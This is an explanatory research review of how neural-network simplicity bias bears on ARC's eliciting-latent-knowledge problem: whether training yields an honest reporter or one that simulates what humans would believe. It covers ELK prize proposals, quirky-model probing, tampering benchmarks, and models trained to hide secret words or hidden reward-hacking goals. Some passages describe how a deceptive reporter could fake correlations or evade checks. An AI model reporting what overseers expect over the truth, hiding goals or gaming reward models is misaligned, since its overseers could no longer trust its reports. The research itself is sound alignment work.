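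The amount of data can't fully explain the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues used 250 training images in their digits experiment, and Pakman and colleagues still found gaps of 8 to 17 points with 300. But Yang's network had 362 parameters, while Pakman's networks had at least 75,958. A network with little more than one parameter per training example has much less freedom to fit the data in ways that generalize badly, so network size may matter as much as dataset size.

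### When random sampling provably works

Guess and check generalizes well if the right function has a large enough prior. Let p be the probability that a random draw computes it. On average, guess and check draws the right function within 1/p attempts, and it stops there if it hasn't already stopped at some other function that fits. Since a function with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 - ε)^N, the chance that guess and check ends with such a function is at most

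(1/p) · (1 - ε)^N.

If p is 2^(-20), about one in a million, then 185 examples are enough to keep the error below 10 percent with 99 percent confidence. The number of weights matters only through its effect on p. Pakman and colleagues found this reasoning in a 2024 paper by Berchenko and in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024). Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues proved that typical networks that fit the data generalize well if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels.

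A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one with many different settings of its weights, which keeps p from being too small. Suppose the teacher has ten inputs, three hidden units and one output. It then has 33 weights, each of which can be -1, 0 or 1. The student has 1,000 hidden units and 11,000 weights. It computes the teacher's function if three of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and the other 997 have an outgoing weight of zero. That fixes 1,030 weights and leaves the other 9,970 free, so p is at least 3^(-1,030). By the formula above, about 11,400 examples would guarantee an error below 10 percent, compared with about 121,000 if all 11,000 weights had to take particular values.

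The proof assumes that a narrow teacher network produced the labels, and nobody knows whether one could in a realistic task. It also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't cover ARC's hidden tampering.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) found a case where random sampling (guess and check) fails. They studied matrix factorization, in which a network multiplies its weight matrices together, with or without a nonlinear function in between, to recover a table of numbers from partial information. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider and can do worse than gradient descent, but that it generalizes better as the network gets deeper.

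For some intuition about the linear case, suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unknown number in its second. If the table has rank one, meaning each row is a multiple of the other, the unknown number must be 6. In a very wide network with random weights, each entry is a sum over many hidden units, and the four entries become almost independent. The three known numbers then carry almost no information about the fourth, as in the look-up table with a separate weight for each input. A very deep network instead multiplies many random matrices together, which stretches one direction far more than the rest, so the product is usually close to rank one. Most settings of the deep network's weights that match the three known numbers should then give a fourth number near 6.

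Depth helps here because it favors low-rank solutions, and the correct solution has low rank. In image classification, the correct solution isn't guaranteed to have low rank, which may be why the experimental results conflict with the theorem and with one another.

| Work | Setting | Wider networks under random sampling | Deeper networks under random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorization | Worse | Better |
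| Peleg and Hein | Images, two classes, at most 32 examples | Almost no change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Images, ten classes, 30 to 600 examples, binary weights | Slightly better in five of six cases | Mixed |

These results concern random sampling. For SGD, Hennick and De Baerdemacker derived their tempered posterior from the observation that, late in training, the weights spread more slowly than in an ordinary random walk, where distance grows as the square root of time. If the batches are large, the steady distribution within a region of parameter space, provided SGD reaches one, is

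p(w) ∝ exp(-L(w) / D), with D = ξ^(2 - 2λ/d).

L(w) is the training loss, ξ is the distance over which the motion is averaged, λ is the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, and d is the spectral dimension, which measures how quickly SGD reaches new volume. The Bayesian posterior for m examples contains the factor exp(-m·L(w)), and raising it to the power 1/(mD) gives the corresponding factor for SGD. SGD therefore favors low loss more strongly than the posterior when mD is below 1 and less strongly when it is above 1. Because D depends on λ and d, the power reflects how easily SGD can move around the region.

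This formula applies inside a region where λ is roughly constant. It doesn't give the probability that SGD enters that region instead of another, and the choice of region usually determines whether the network learns a good function or a bad one. Scherlis and Belrose think the posterior poorly predicts SGD's behavior inside a region, since SGD's noise is stronger in directions where the loss rises steeply. They find it more reasonable that volume governs the choice between regions. In their version of the hypothesis, the chance that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to the initial probability of the larger neighborhood around it.

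### The volume around one trained network

Guess and check can't produce a language model, and nobody has run the Wang-Landau algorithm on one. But researchers can start from a trained model and measure how far its weights can move before its behavior changes. Scherlis and Belrose define a network's local volume as the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the surrounding region where its outputs stay almost the same. They measure the change in outputs by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The region includes only weights reachable in a straight line from the trained weights without exceeding the limit.

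To estimate this volume, they pick many random directions and search along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. Volume in n dimensions grows as r^n, so they average r^n over the directions and multiply by a known constant. They also correct for the initialization distribution. Without this correction, the volume could be infinite, because some weights have no effect. In one dataset of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value.

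The average is very hard to estimate when n is large. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction with a distance of 1.1 contributes about 10^140,000 times as much as one with a distance of 1.0. A few extremely rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a sample of 100 directions will almost certainly miss them. The simple estimate is right on average but usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

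Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling flat directions, in which the outputs change slowly, more often than steep ones, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They identified the flat directions from the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps during training. Because the estimate is right on average, it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1,000 times the true volume or more. A method that gives a much larger answer is therefore almost certainly closer to the truth. They still don't know how close their best estimates are to the true volume.

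The researchers applied the method to two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both fit the clean training images, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It also had a smaller local volume, even when the researchers measured outputs only on the clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

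However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time it began to do much worse on new images. The paper's explanation is that the extra objective at first slowed all learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. A large local volume can therefore also mean that a network has learned little, so comparing the volumes of two networks makes sense only if they fit the training data about equally well.

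The language model Pythia 31M shows the same effect of learning. Its local volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly. This means its description length, the number of bits needed to specify the model, grew as it learned more about text. A falling volume during training therefore does not indicate that a model is going wrong.

### Why more data can favor a smaller region

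The comparison with poisoned networks suggests that good solutions have large volumes, but in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found many good solutions with small volumes. They defined volume as the size of the region around a trained network where the training loss stays below a fixed limit. They trained networks on different amounts of correctly labeled data and measured all the volumes on the same small training set.

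One of their networks reached 97.7 percent accuracy on new digits after training on all 60,000 MNIST images, and 67.5 percent after training on only 60 of them. Both solutions fit those 60 images, but the less accurate one had a much larger volume when the researchers measured the loss on those images. Gradient descent on the small set always found solutions like the less accurate one.

Almost every solution's volume shrank as the dataset grew, but the volume of a solution trained without the new examples fell sharply because it got some of them wrong. The volume of the solution trained on the larger set then became the largest of those compared. Similarly, in the 27-setting unit, a third example raised AND's share from 1/15 to 1/2, although AND's own volume stayed the same.

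This helps a good model only if the bad models don't fit the added data. When Fan and colleagues added mislabeled images equal to about 3 percent of the training set, the resulting networks also usually had noticeably smaller volumes than normally trained ones, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10. A small volume alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned more of the truth or memorized errors.

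For image classifiers, the largest distance a network could move before its loss crossed the limit was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of examples. This held over three orders of magnitude of dataset size. For the MNIST network above, α was about -0.18, so ten times as much data reduced the distance by about a third. If that network had a million weights, the same increase in data would shrink its volume by a factor of more than 10^180,000.

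The pattern did not hold for two tasks, classifying points on a rolled-up surface (a Swiss roll) and arithmetic with remainders after division by 97. With enough training data, gradient descent on these tasks sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than solutions trained on even more data. Fan and colleagues pointed out that this need not contradict the volume hypothesis, because there may be many more of the smaller-volume solutions.

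A function's total volume includes every parameter setting that computes it, while local volume covers only the neighborhood of one such setting. Suppose function A has a single region of volume 10^(-50), while function B has ten billion regions of volume 10^(-55) each. The local volume of a trained network would be 100,000 times as large if it computed A than if it computed B. But B's total volume would be 100,000 times A's, so random sampling would find B far more often.

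Some of these extra regions are easy to count because they come from rearranging a layer's hidden units, which doesn't change the function. A layer with 1,024 hidden units has about 10^2,640 such arrangements. This number is usually the same for two functions that both use all the units, so it doesn't affect their relative odds. Differences in the number of solutions that aren't just rearrangements of each other do affect the odds, but measuring the neighborhood of one trained network can't reveal them.

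In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only after much more training. The solutions that generalize may have smaller local volumes but a larger total volume than those that don't. When Fan and colleagues extended training on the arithmetic task from 500 to 5,000 epochs, the local volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by the group that ran the molecular simulations, reports that networks that generalize have the larger total volume, and that gradient training gets stuck among networks that don't generalize, because it lowers the loss too fast. Both results could be true if the solutions that generalize are individually small but very numerous, though the two groups didn't study identical networks.

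The share of bad models in the posterior depends on total volumes. The Wang-Landau method measures these, but it groups networks by test score, so it can't separate two functions that make the same number of errors. Researchers can use local volume to compare particular networks of any size, but it leaves out other regions where the same behavior occurs. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behavior. That volume would almost exactly equal the probability that SGD produces the behavior, so measuring it would test the volume hypothesis directly.

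## Arguments about whether truthful reporting or human simulation is simpler

Researchers have argued about which of ARC's two reporters, the direct translator or the human simulator, has the shorter description, but nobody has measured the reporters' volumes. Simplicity bias should make a truthful reporter likely if the translator's description is shorter, but if the simulator's is shorter, it favors a reporter whose answers match what people would have believed anyway.

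### A dictionary or a model of the human

Christiano described the hopeful view in his 2021 post *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. An AI that does its task well already has a model of the world, and there may be a simple way to put that model into words. He thought many of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect something like this to work.

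The translator is like a dictionary: it needs a rule for computing the value of each human concept from the predictor's variables. The simulator needs the concepts plus everything a person believes about how they relate. For example, it has to represent that diamonds don't move by themselves and that a screen in front of a camera can hide a theft. It also needs a procedure for inferring the likely causes of the footage.

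Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a complexity penalty to the reporter's training loss. In their pseudocode, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights. The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly, so the penalty would determine which one training favors. They also suggested training a reporter to answer only one precise question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A translator for that question needs very few rules, while a simulator still needs most of the human's model, because almost anything in the footage could affect what a person concludes about the diamond.

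### What happens as the predictor grows

The simulator's description contains the human's model, a method of inference and a way to extract the predicted footage. None of these has to get longer for a larger predictor. The translator's rules refer to the predictor's own variables, so they may get longer as the predictor grows, with no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues concluded that for a large enough predictor the simulator would be simpler than the translator, even if the reporter answers only one narrow question.

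Their example was counting the people in a room. If the predictor reasons about solid objects, the rule for "person" might be short. If it reasons about molecules, the rule has to specify which arrangements of molecules are people, and it may get even longer if the predictor reasons about atoms or physical fields. They conceded that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They expected the same effect from less tidy mismatches, in which an AI uses concepts that people have no words for.

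A more exact version uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a few fixed rules update each cell based on its neighbors. The predictor simulates individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they explain what they see using a few types of object, such as one that stays still and another that has size 5 and moves diagonally.

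To report where an object is, the translator must store the pattern of cells that makes it up, while the simulator stores only how the object behaves. The pattern takes very few bits for an object of five cells. For an object that behaves the same way but fills a square 1,000 cells wide, the pattern takes a million bits, and the description of its behavior hardly changes.

However, a pattern can sometimes be described more briefly than by listing its cells. A program could specify "the smallest pattern that moves diagonally at this speed" and search for it. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar idea for diamonds. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, such as that they are hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle. The reporter would contain these facts, and training would find a function of the predictor's variables that matches them. But "whatever people would call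 a diamond" also matches the facts, so the search could find the simulator.

In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, also from 2021, Christiano stated the comparison in general terms. Let S′ be the set of world histories that the AI's model can represent, and S the set that the human's model can represent. An honest reporter infers which histories in S′ are likely, converts them to histories in S with a map c, and answers from the result. A simulating reporter infers the history in S directly from the observations. It needs the human's beliefs about which histories are likely and what observations each would produce, but it doesn't need c.

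The AI's model and c together mostly determine the human's model, but Christiano argued that specifying the human's model through c may well not be shorter than describing it directly. People could have arrived at their model by looking for simple explanations of what they observe, which would give it a short direct description. He saw no reason why choosing a simple c should produce the same model. But he also wrote that the whole argument "feels kind of shaky", and that someone should check it against detailed examples.

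### From bits to odds

The coding theorem suggests a way to turn this comparison into a ratio of volumes. If a function with a description of K bits has a prior of roughly 2^(-K), and both reporters fit the training data, then

log2(odds in favor of the translator) ≈ simulator bits - translator bits.

Both lengths are conditional on the predictor, meaning they count only the bits needed to describe the reporter to someone who already has the predictor's weights.

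This is a heuristic, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on a function's volume. The odds would also be less extreme if the slope a in the practical version of the bound were below 1.

As an invented example, suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits and the translator takes one bit for every 100 variables in the predictor.

| Variables in the predictor | Translator bits | Simulator bits | Odds |
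|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^2,709 to 1 for the translator |
| 998,000 | 9,980 | 10,000 | about a million to 1 for the translator |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | even |
| 1,002,000 | 10,020 | 10,000 | about a million to 1 for the simulator |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10^3,010 to 1 for the simulator |

The two lengths are equal when the predictor has a million variables. Around that point, making the predictor 0.4 percent larger changes the odds from a million to one in favor of the translator to a million to one against it. The shorter of the two is therefore strongly favored unless their lengths are almost equal.

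The two reporters' lengths would rarely be nearly equal by chance. Suppose an expert's best guess is that they are equal, with a standard error of 1,000 bits. The chance that they are within 20 bits of each other is about 1.6 percent. In nearly all the other cases, one reporter has almost all of their combined volume. The expert should give the simulator a 50 percent chance of winning because they don't know which reporter is simpler, not because half of all training runs would produce each one.

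Large differences in complexity also explain why small changes to the training method often fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals, some of which suggested rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. This was meant to favor the translator, since only its answers differ between two scenes with the same footage when the diamond is gone in one of them. But a modified simulator can use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations that a person would find believable. If this modification adds 100 bits to a simulator that was 2,000 bits simpler than the translator, the simulator is still 1,900 bits simpler.

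### Computing time

A short program can take a long time to run, so a penalty on computing time might favor a different reporter than a penalty on program length would. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the whole video, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed.

Christiano and colleagues first asked whether this penalty would also fail as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may have to examine a great many of them to answer almost any question. But the simulator's computing time can grow too, because it imitates a person who reasons as well as possible, and in a hard case there is nearly always more reasoning to do. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, which may save more computation as the predictor becomes more powerful.

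The counterexample is a training set in which the human's inference problems are fairly easy. If the simulator can solve them all with a fixed amount of work, a large enough predictor again makes the translator slower than the simulator. Adding problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a message without the key, might not help, because the predictor might fail on them too and leave the translator no answer to look up. To avoid the counterexample, the training set would need questions that are hard to answer from the footage, but whose answers the predictor has already worked out and the labelers know.

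They wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, because they couldn't rule out a training set that gives the direct translator a large enough advantage. They would have been satisfied even if honesty weren't the fastest strategy overall, as long as the fastest reporter contained a direct translator that researchers might find a way to extract.

A related penalty also counts the time the predictor spends computing each result that the reporter uses. Suppose the predictor works through events in order. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage in case a later clue reveals the theft. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain what people will believe,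 but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it has proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so finishes sooner than an honest one and gives the wrong answer.

Christiano and colleagues thought that simulation might become slower if trainers compared a reporter's answers across many inputs. In one example, a certain action leads to camera tampering 49 percent of the time, but people don't know about the connection. The diamond looks safe in half of the cases with this action. The simulator attributes half of these to tampering and half to a successful defense, so it reports tampering in 25 percent of cases, a safe diamond in 25 percent, and both in only 0.5 percent. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6 percent. Trainers could penalize the simulator for this suspicious mismatch. A bad reporter could learn to fake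 the expected correlations, but that takes extra computing time, and Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that the bad reporter would always have the advantage.

Most neural networks have no explicit penalty on computation time, but a fixed number of layers imposes a similar limit. A reporter with ten layers can perform only ten steps in sequence, though it can do many operations in parallel at each step. Adding up evidence from a million variables is easy to do in parallel, but reasoning from footage to its causes may take a long chain of steps, each dependent on the last. Limited depth could therefore penalize the simulator more than a limit on total operations would. The parity experiments fit this idea, since transformers behaved more like a long program that needs few layers than a short one that needs many.

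Truthful reporting's advantage from needing fewer steps is uncertain, because a rough imitation of human judgment may also need few. Language models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them many more steps than they have layers. If a network's prior follows circuit size instead of program length, every repeated operation adds to the description, so the prior penalizes both truthful reporting and human simulation for computing time as well as complexity.

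### The cost of labeling mistakes

When labelers make mistakes, the plain translator no longer fits the training data. A truthful reporter can still fit the data by storing a list of the questions where it must give the opposite answer.

Suppose 100 of the million yes/no answers in the training set are wrong. There are about 10^442 ways to choose 100 questions from a million, so a truthful reporter needs log2(10^442), or about 1,470, extra bits to list the exceptions. The simulator needs no extra bits to predict the mistakes, because it models the beliefs that caused them. In the invented example above, this difference would move the crossover from 1,000,000 variables to 853,000.

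If the descriptions of a truthful reporter and a human simulator are equally long, even one labeling mistake matters. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that one wrong label gives an AI a reason to learn what the questioner thinks is true, and that without mistakes the choice might be like a coin flip. A truthful reporter would need about 20 extra bits to specify which of a million questions was mislabeled, so a single mistake that the simulator predicts would favor the simulator by a million to one. If one description is thousands of bits shorter, it is strongly favored even with perfect labels.

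The simulator saves bits only on mistakes that follow from what people believe. If a labeler presses the wrong key, neither reporter can predict the mistake, so both have to store it as an exception. If 40 of the 100 mistakes are of this kind, the simulator has to store about 640 bits of exceptions, which reduces its advantage from 1,470 bits to about 830.

A strong bias toward the translator would make some mistakes tolerable. If its description is 5,000 bits shorter than the simulator's, it can afford to store nearly 400 exceptions in a million answers. Christiano and colleagues made the same point without the numbers, and for this reason they treated labeling mistakes as less fundamental than the bias of the learning method. They also suggested ways to reduce the number of mistakes:

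- Penalize an answer only when a person is sure that some alternative is better, so that harmless differences between the truth and people's answers don't count as errors.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be wrong, and leave out any question on which the labeler then becomes unsure.
- Look for the few examples that have the most influence on whether the reporter is honest, and relabel or remove them.
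- Use a learning method that needs fewer examples. If 10,000 labels are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will probably mean no mistakes at all.

They warned that methods for learning from less data could themselves favor the human simulator, especially if the reporter learns quickly by reusing parts of the predictor.

### Starting from a pretrained model

A predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already needs a model of people, whereas the argument for the translator assumed that the simulator has to build a model of human belief from nothing. Christiano pointed out in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people, but might have to build new machinery to put the predictor's other knowledge into words. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may already have a very good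 model of what people believe and say.

The simulator then needs only enough bits to point to an existing model of human belief, not enough to specify the whole model. If the pointer takes 500 bits and the full model takes 10,000, the crossover in the invented example falls from a million variables to 50,000. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless paid little attention to this case, because they reasoned that a reporter prevented from reusing the predictor's model of people could build its own, and that this could still be simpler than translating. Their counterexample therefore doesn't depend on pretraining, though pretraining could make the problem appear much sooner.

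Pretraining may also shorten the translator. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger's 2021 reply to Christiano, compares two ways of answering questions from the same world model, which deduces statements in an internal language. The honest method translates the question into that language and reads off the answer. The mimicking method searches for a deduced statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q", so it can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it.

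Considered alone, the honest method takes many more bits, because it has to specify how natural language corresponds to the internal language. But a world model that contains people must already include a lot of information about how people use words. Hubinger thought it very plausible that the honest method could reuse this information and eliminate its disadvantage. The two methods would then be equally simple, so something else would still have to favor honesty.

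He also described two cases where the reuse fails. If the world model represents people as networks of neurons, it contains the meanings of words, but no short rule can pick them out. If it instead represents human reasoning at a higher level, including its biases, the simplest way to reuse that representation copies the biases too, so the supposedly honest method gives the same answers as the one that mimics humans.

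Christiano had proposed a training method that would force the sharing of information. It specifies the rules for honest answers first and then fills in the model of people, requiring their predicted answers to agree with the honest ones. This requirement rules out most possible models of people, so the bits used to specify language reduce the number needed later. Hubinger found flaws in each version he analyzed. In one version, the answers only have to agree on questions the people can understand, so the simplest model that meets the requirement is one of people who understand nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version.

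Another way to use a starting point is to build the predictor in stages and update the reporter at each one. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to three entries that proposed this. While the predictor is small, the translator is the simpler reporter, so training should find it. After that, the translator only has to take fewer bits to update than to replace. In the invented example, each additional 10,000 variables would lengthen the translator by 100 bits, while switching to a simulator would take 10,000 bits, or 500 with a pretrained model of people. The reporter could then stay honest long after the predictor had passed the size at which a simulator becomes simpler than a translator. This resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers that an AI trained to be honest early on will remain so because that takes only small updates.

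The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, it might begin by tracking whole objects and later start to simulate cells. It could phase in the new method gradually by giving it a small weight in an average of the two. But the reporter needs a complete translation of the new method as soon as that method affects predictions at all. If the translation takes 15,000 bits and a human simulator takes 10,000, training would add the simulator. The reporter would then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people about the rest.

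### Whether natural concepts make translation short

The invented example assumes that the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the predictor. Some researchers, however, expect an AI to share many human concepts because the world itself makes those concepts useful.

*Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe but may use different internal variables to do so. It studies when one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's, and proves that such a translation must exist if the variables meet certain conditions. Roughly, an internal variable has to account for everything that different parts of the observations have in common, and it must be possible to determine its value from each part.

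For example, suppose two agents watch a thousand flips of a bent coin. Either the first 500 flips or the last 500 are enough to estimate the coin's bias, which is how often it lands heads. Any variable that fully accounts for what the two halves have in common must therefore determine the bias. An agent with an unfamiliar model of the coin still has to represent the bias in some form.

The theorems also cover cases where the conditions hold only approximately. This is encouraging for ordinary concepts such as the location of a table, which many separate observations reveal. It is less encouraging for a diamond behind a perfectly rigged camera, because no part of the footage shows whether the diamond is there. Such cases may be too rare to violate the conditions by much on average, so an approximate guarantee could hold even if the translation fails in exactly those cases. Proving that a translation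 exists also doesn't show that it is short.

The translator's length depends on how many of the predictor's features each concept involves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relates translation between two systems of concepts to a linear map, which computes each feature in one system as a weighted sum of the features in the other. If a concept depends on every predictor feature, the number of weights grows in proportion to the predictor's size, as in the invented example. But if a concept depends on only 100 features out of a million, specifying which 100 takes about 1,470 bits, the same as for the list of labeling mistakes, and 8 bits for each weight adds 800. Doubling the number of features then adds only about 100 bits. A translator for that one concept wouldn't reach 10,000 bits until the predictor had around 10^29 features.

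ARC's counterexample therefore requires human concepts to involve more and more of the predictor's variables as the predictor grows. Christiano allowed for the opposite in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, listing the hope that c is simple after all. Christiano and colleagues also thought that language models might think mostly in human concepts, but that some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation in human terms.

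Natural concepts could shorten the simulator as well. Any model that predicts people benefits from a concept of what they believe, so a pretrained model may represent "people think the diamond is there" as compactly as "the diamond is there". In the simplest case, a single neuron would represent each, and a reporter could read either one with about the same number of bits. Christiano and colleagues mentioned the risk of finding the wrong neuron, and suggested that a neuron's connections to other neurons might reveal which one it is.

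## Experiments on whether models trained on easy questions answer hard ones truthfully

ARC's direct translator and human simulator give different answers only to questions that people would get wrong. But researchers need to know the right answers to test a reporter on these questions. Many experiments therefore use ordinary questions and invent a person who gets some of them wrong.

### Alice and Bob

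Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions as two characters. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob thinks the largest city in a region is its capital, and in addition problems he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight pretrained models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

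They then trained linear probes to report the answer from a model's internal activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, so it is about the simplest reporter possible. In the main experiment, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice answering, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob answering.

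A probe can fit the training data by reporting either the correct answer or the answer the character in the prompt is about to give. These are the same when Alice is answering, but they differ when Bob makes a mistake. A probe that reports Bob's answer even when it is wrong corresponds to the human simulator.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On hard questions, a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, and a probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts scored 0.53. The best kind of probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

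| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, comparing both possible answers to each question | 75% |
| Difference between average activations for true and false, comparing both answers | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the question alone | 68% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search, trained on all questions | 15% |

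Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It uses labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true", so it can't learn the labelers' mistakes. It did much worse when its training included the hard questions and Bob's prompts. This counts against the hope of training it directly on questions that nobody can answer.

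The same training data could produce either kind of probe, depending on the layer. Probes in the middle layers usually reported the correct answer even when Bob was about to get it wrong, while probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing was at least 95 percent of the best layer's. Applying this rule doesn't require the answers to the hard questions, but the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen how each layer did on Bob's questions.

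They also drew ten million linear probes at random and reversed any that did worse than guessing on Alice's easy questions. Probes that tracked the truth and probes that tracked the character's answer were both fairly common. This comes close to measuring the volume of each kind of reporter on top of a fixed predictor. However, the probes only had to beat guessing on the easy questions, and estimating each kind's share of the posterior would require keeping only the probes that get those questions right.

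The researchers also had a method for cases where no reporter can be trusted. They recorded how the probes in every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95. The detector was less accurate on datasets where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it wasn't just detecting his name. It can flag a suspect answer but doesn't provide the correct one.

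These results are encouraging, but Bob is a much easier test than ARC's human simulator. His mistakes follow short rules, and the researchers added them with small changes to a model that could already answer many of the questions correctly. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe's recovery fell from 76 to 69 percent. Well-informed people would also give the correct answers, so a probe that tracked an expert's beliefs would pass every test with Bob but still fail on tampering that no expert could detect.

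### Sensors, weak supervisors and reward models

An earlier experiment was closer to the SmartVault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on several proxies for an outcome, much as a camera and an alarm are proxies for the diamond's safety. They then trained probes and fine-tuned models only on cases where the proxies were accurate, and tested whether these could predict the real outcome in other cases. A reporter that only predicts the proxies would fit the training data perfectly.

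Mallen and colleagues pointed out that this setup doesn't teach the model the real outcome. If a reporter fails, it may have learned to follow the proxies, or the model may never have represented what happened. Quirky models avoid this ambiguity because fine-tuning on Alice's answers teaches them the truth. A probe trained on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels scored about 0.86, almost as high as on Alice's, so the models still represented the truth when answering as Bob.

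In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels that contained errors, to test whether the models would still use their existing knowledge or copy their supervisor's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues saw a related effect in two of their datasets, where the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes. On the questions about capitals, a probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.89 at recognizing the true answers, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on Alice's.

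A model is more likely to learn to report truthfully when the mistakes in its training data are hard to learn, because copying them takes extra bits. But how hard they are to learn depends on who makes them. A model pretrained on human writing may copy human mistakes more readily than Bob's odd rules or the errors of a weaker AI.

Training can also favor something other than truthful reporting or simulating the labeler. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which learn from human judgments to score other models' outputs. They built 69 pairs of training and test conditions in which the test data differed systematically from the training data. By default, the reward models favored personas that resemble internet text instead of learning to judge whether an output follows instructions.

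Methods that work on a model's internal representations generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still often failed to distinguish following instructions from behaviors that merely accompany it. The reward models had inherited a preference from pretraining that a network with random weights would not be expected to have. Estimating the probability p of a bad reporter therefore requires considering more than the translator and the human simulator, because other reporters fit the same labels and pretraining may favor some of them.

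### Models that hide what they know

More recent experiments test whether researchers can recover information a model has learned not to reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of Taboo in which it gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model must have inferred it.

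The researchers recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internals. One internal method, the logit lens, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and checks which words they would produce. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activations down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This shows that a model trained to conceal a piece of knowledge can still hold it in a form that fairly simple tools can find. But the secret is a single common word, and anyone who guesses it can check it against the hints. There might be no human word for an unusual state of the vault, and no similar way to check a guess about it.

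Researchers have also trained models to hide goals, which are harder to describe in a single word. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so. Four human teams had investigated the original in an auditing game, and the copy lets other researchers test their auditing methods. As in the Taboo experiment, the researchers know the secret because they planted it.

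Another approach is to train the reporter as part of the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside a language model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal the model's latent knowledge. Other researchers have trained separate decoders that answer questions about activations. All of these are reporters in ARC's sense, and training could likewise produce either a reporter that translates the model's latent knowledge or one that gives answers the trainers would accept.

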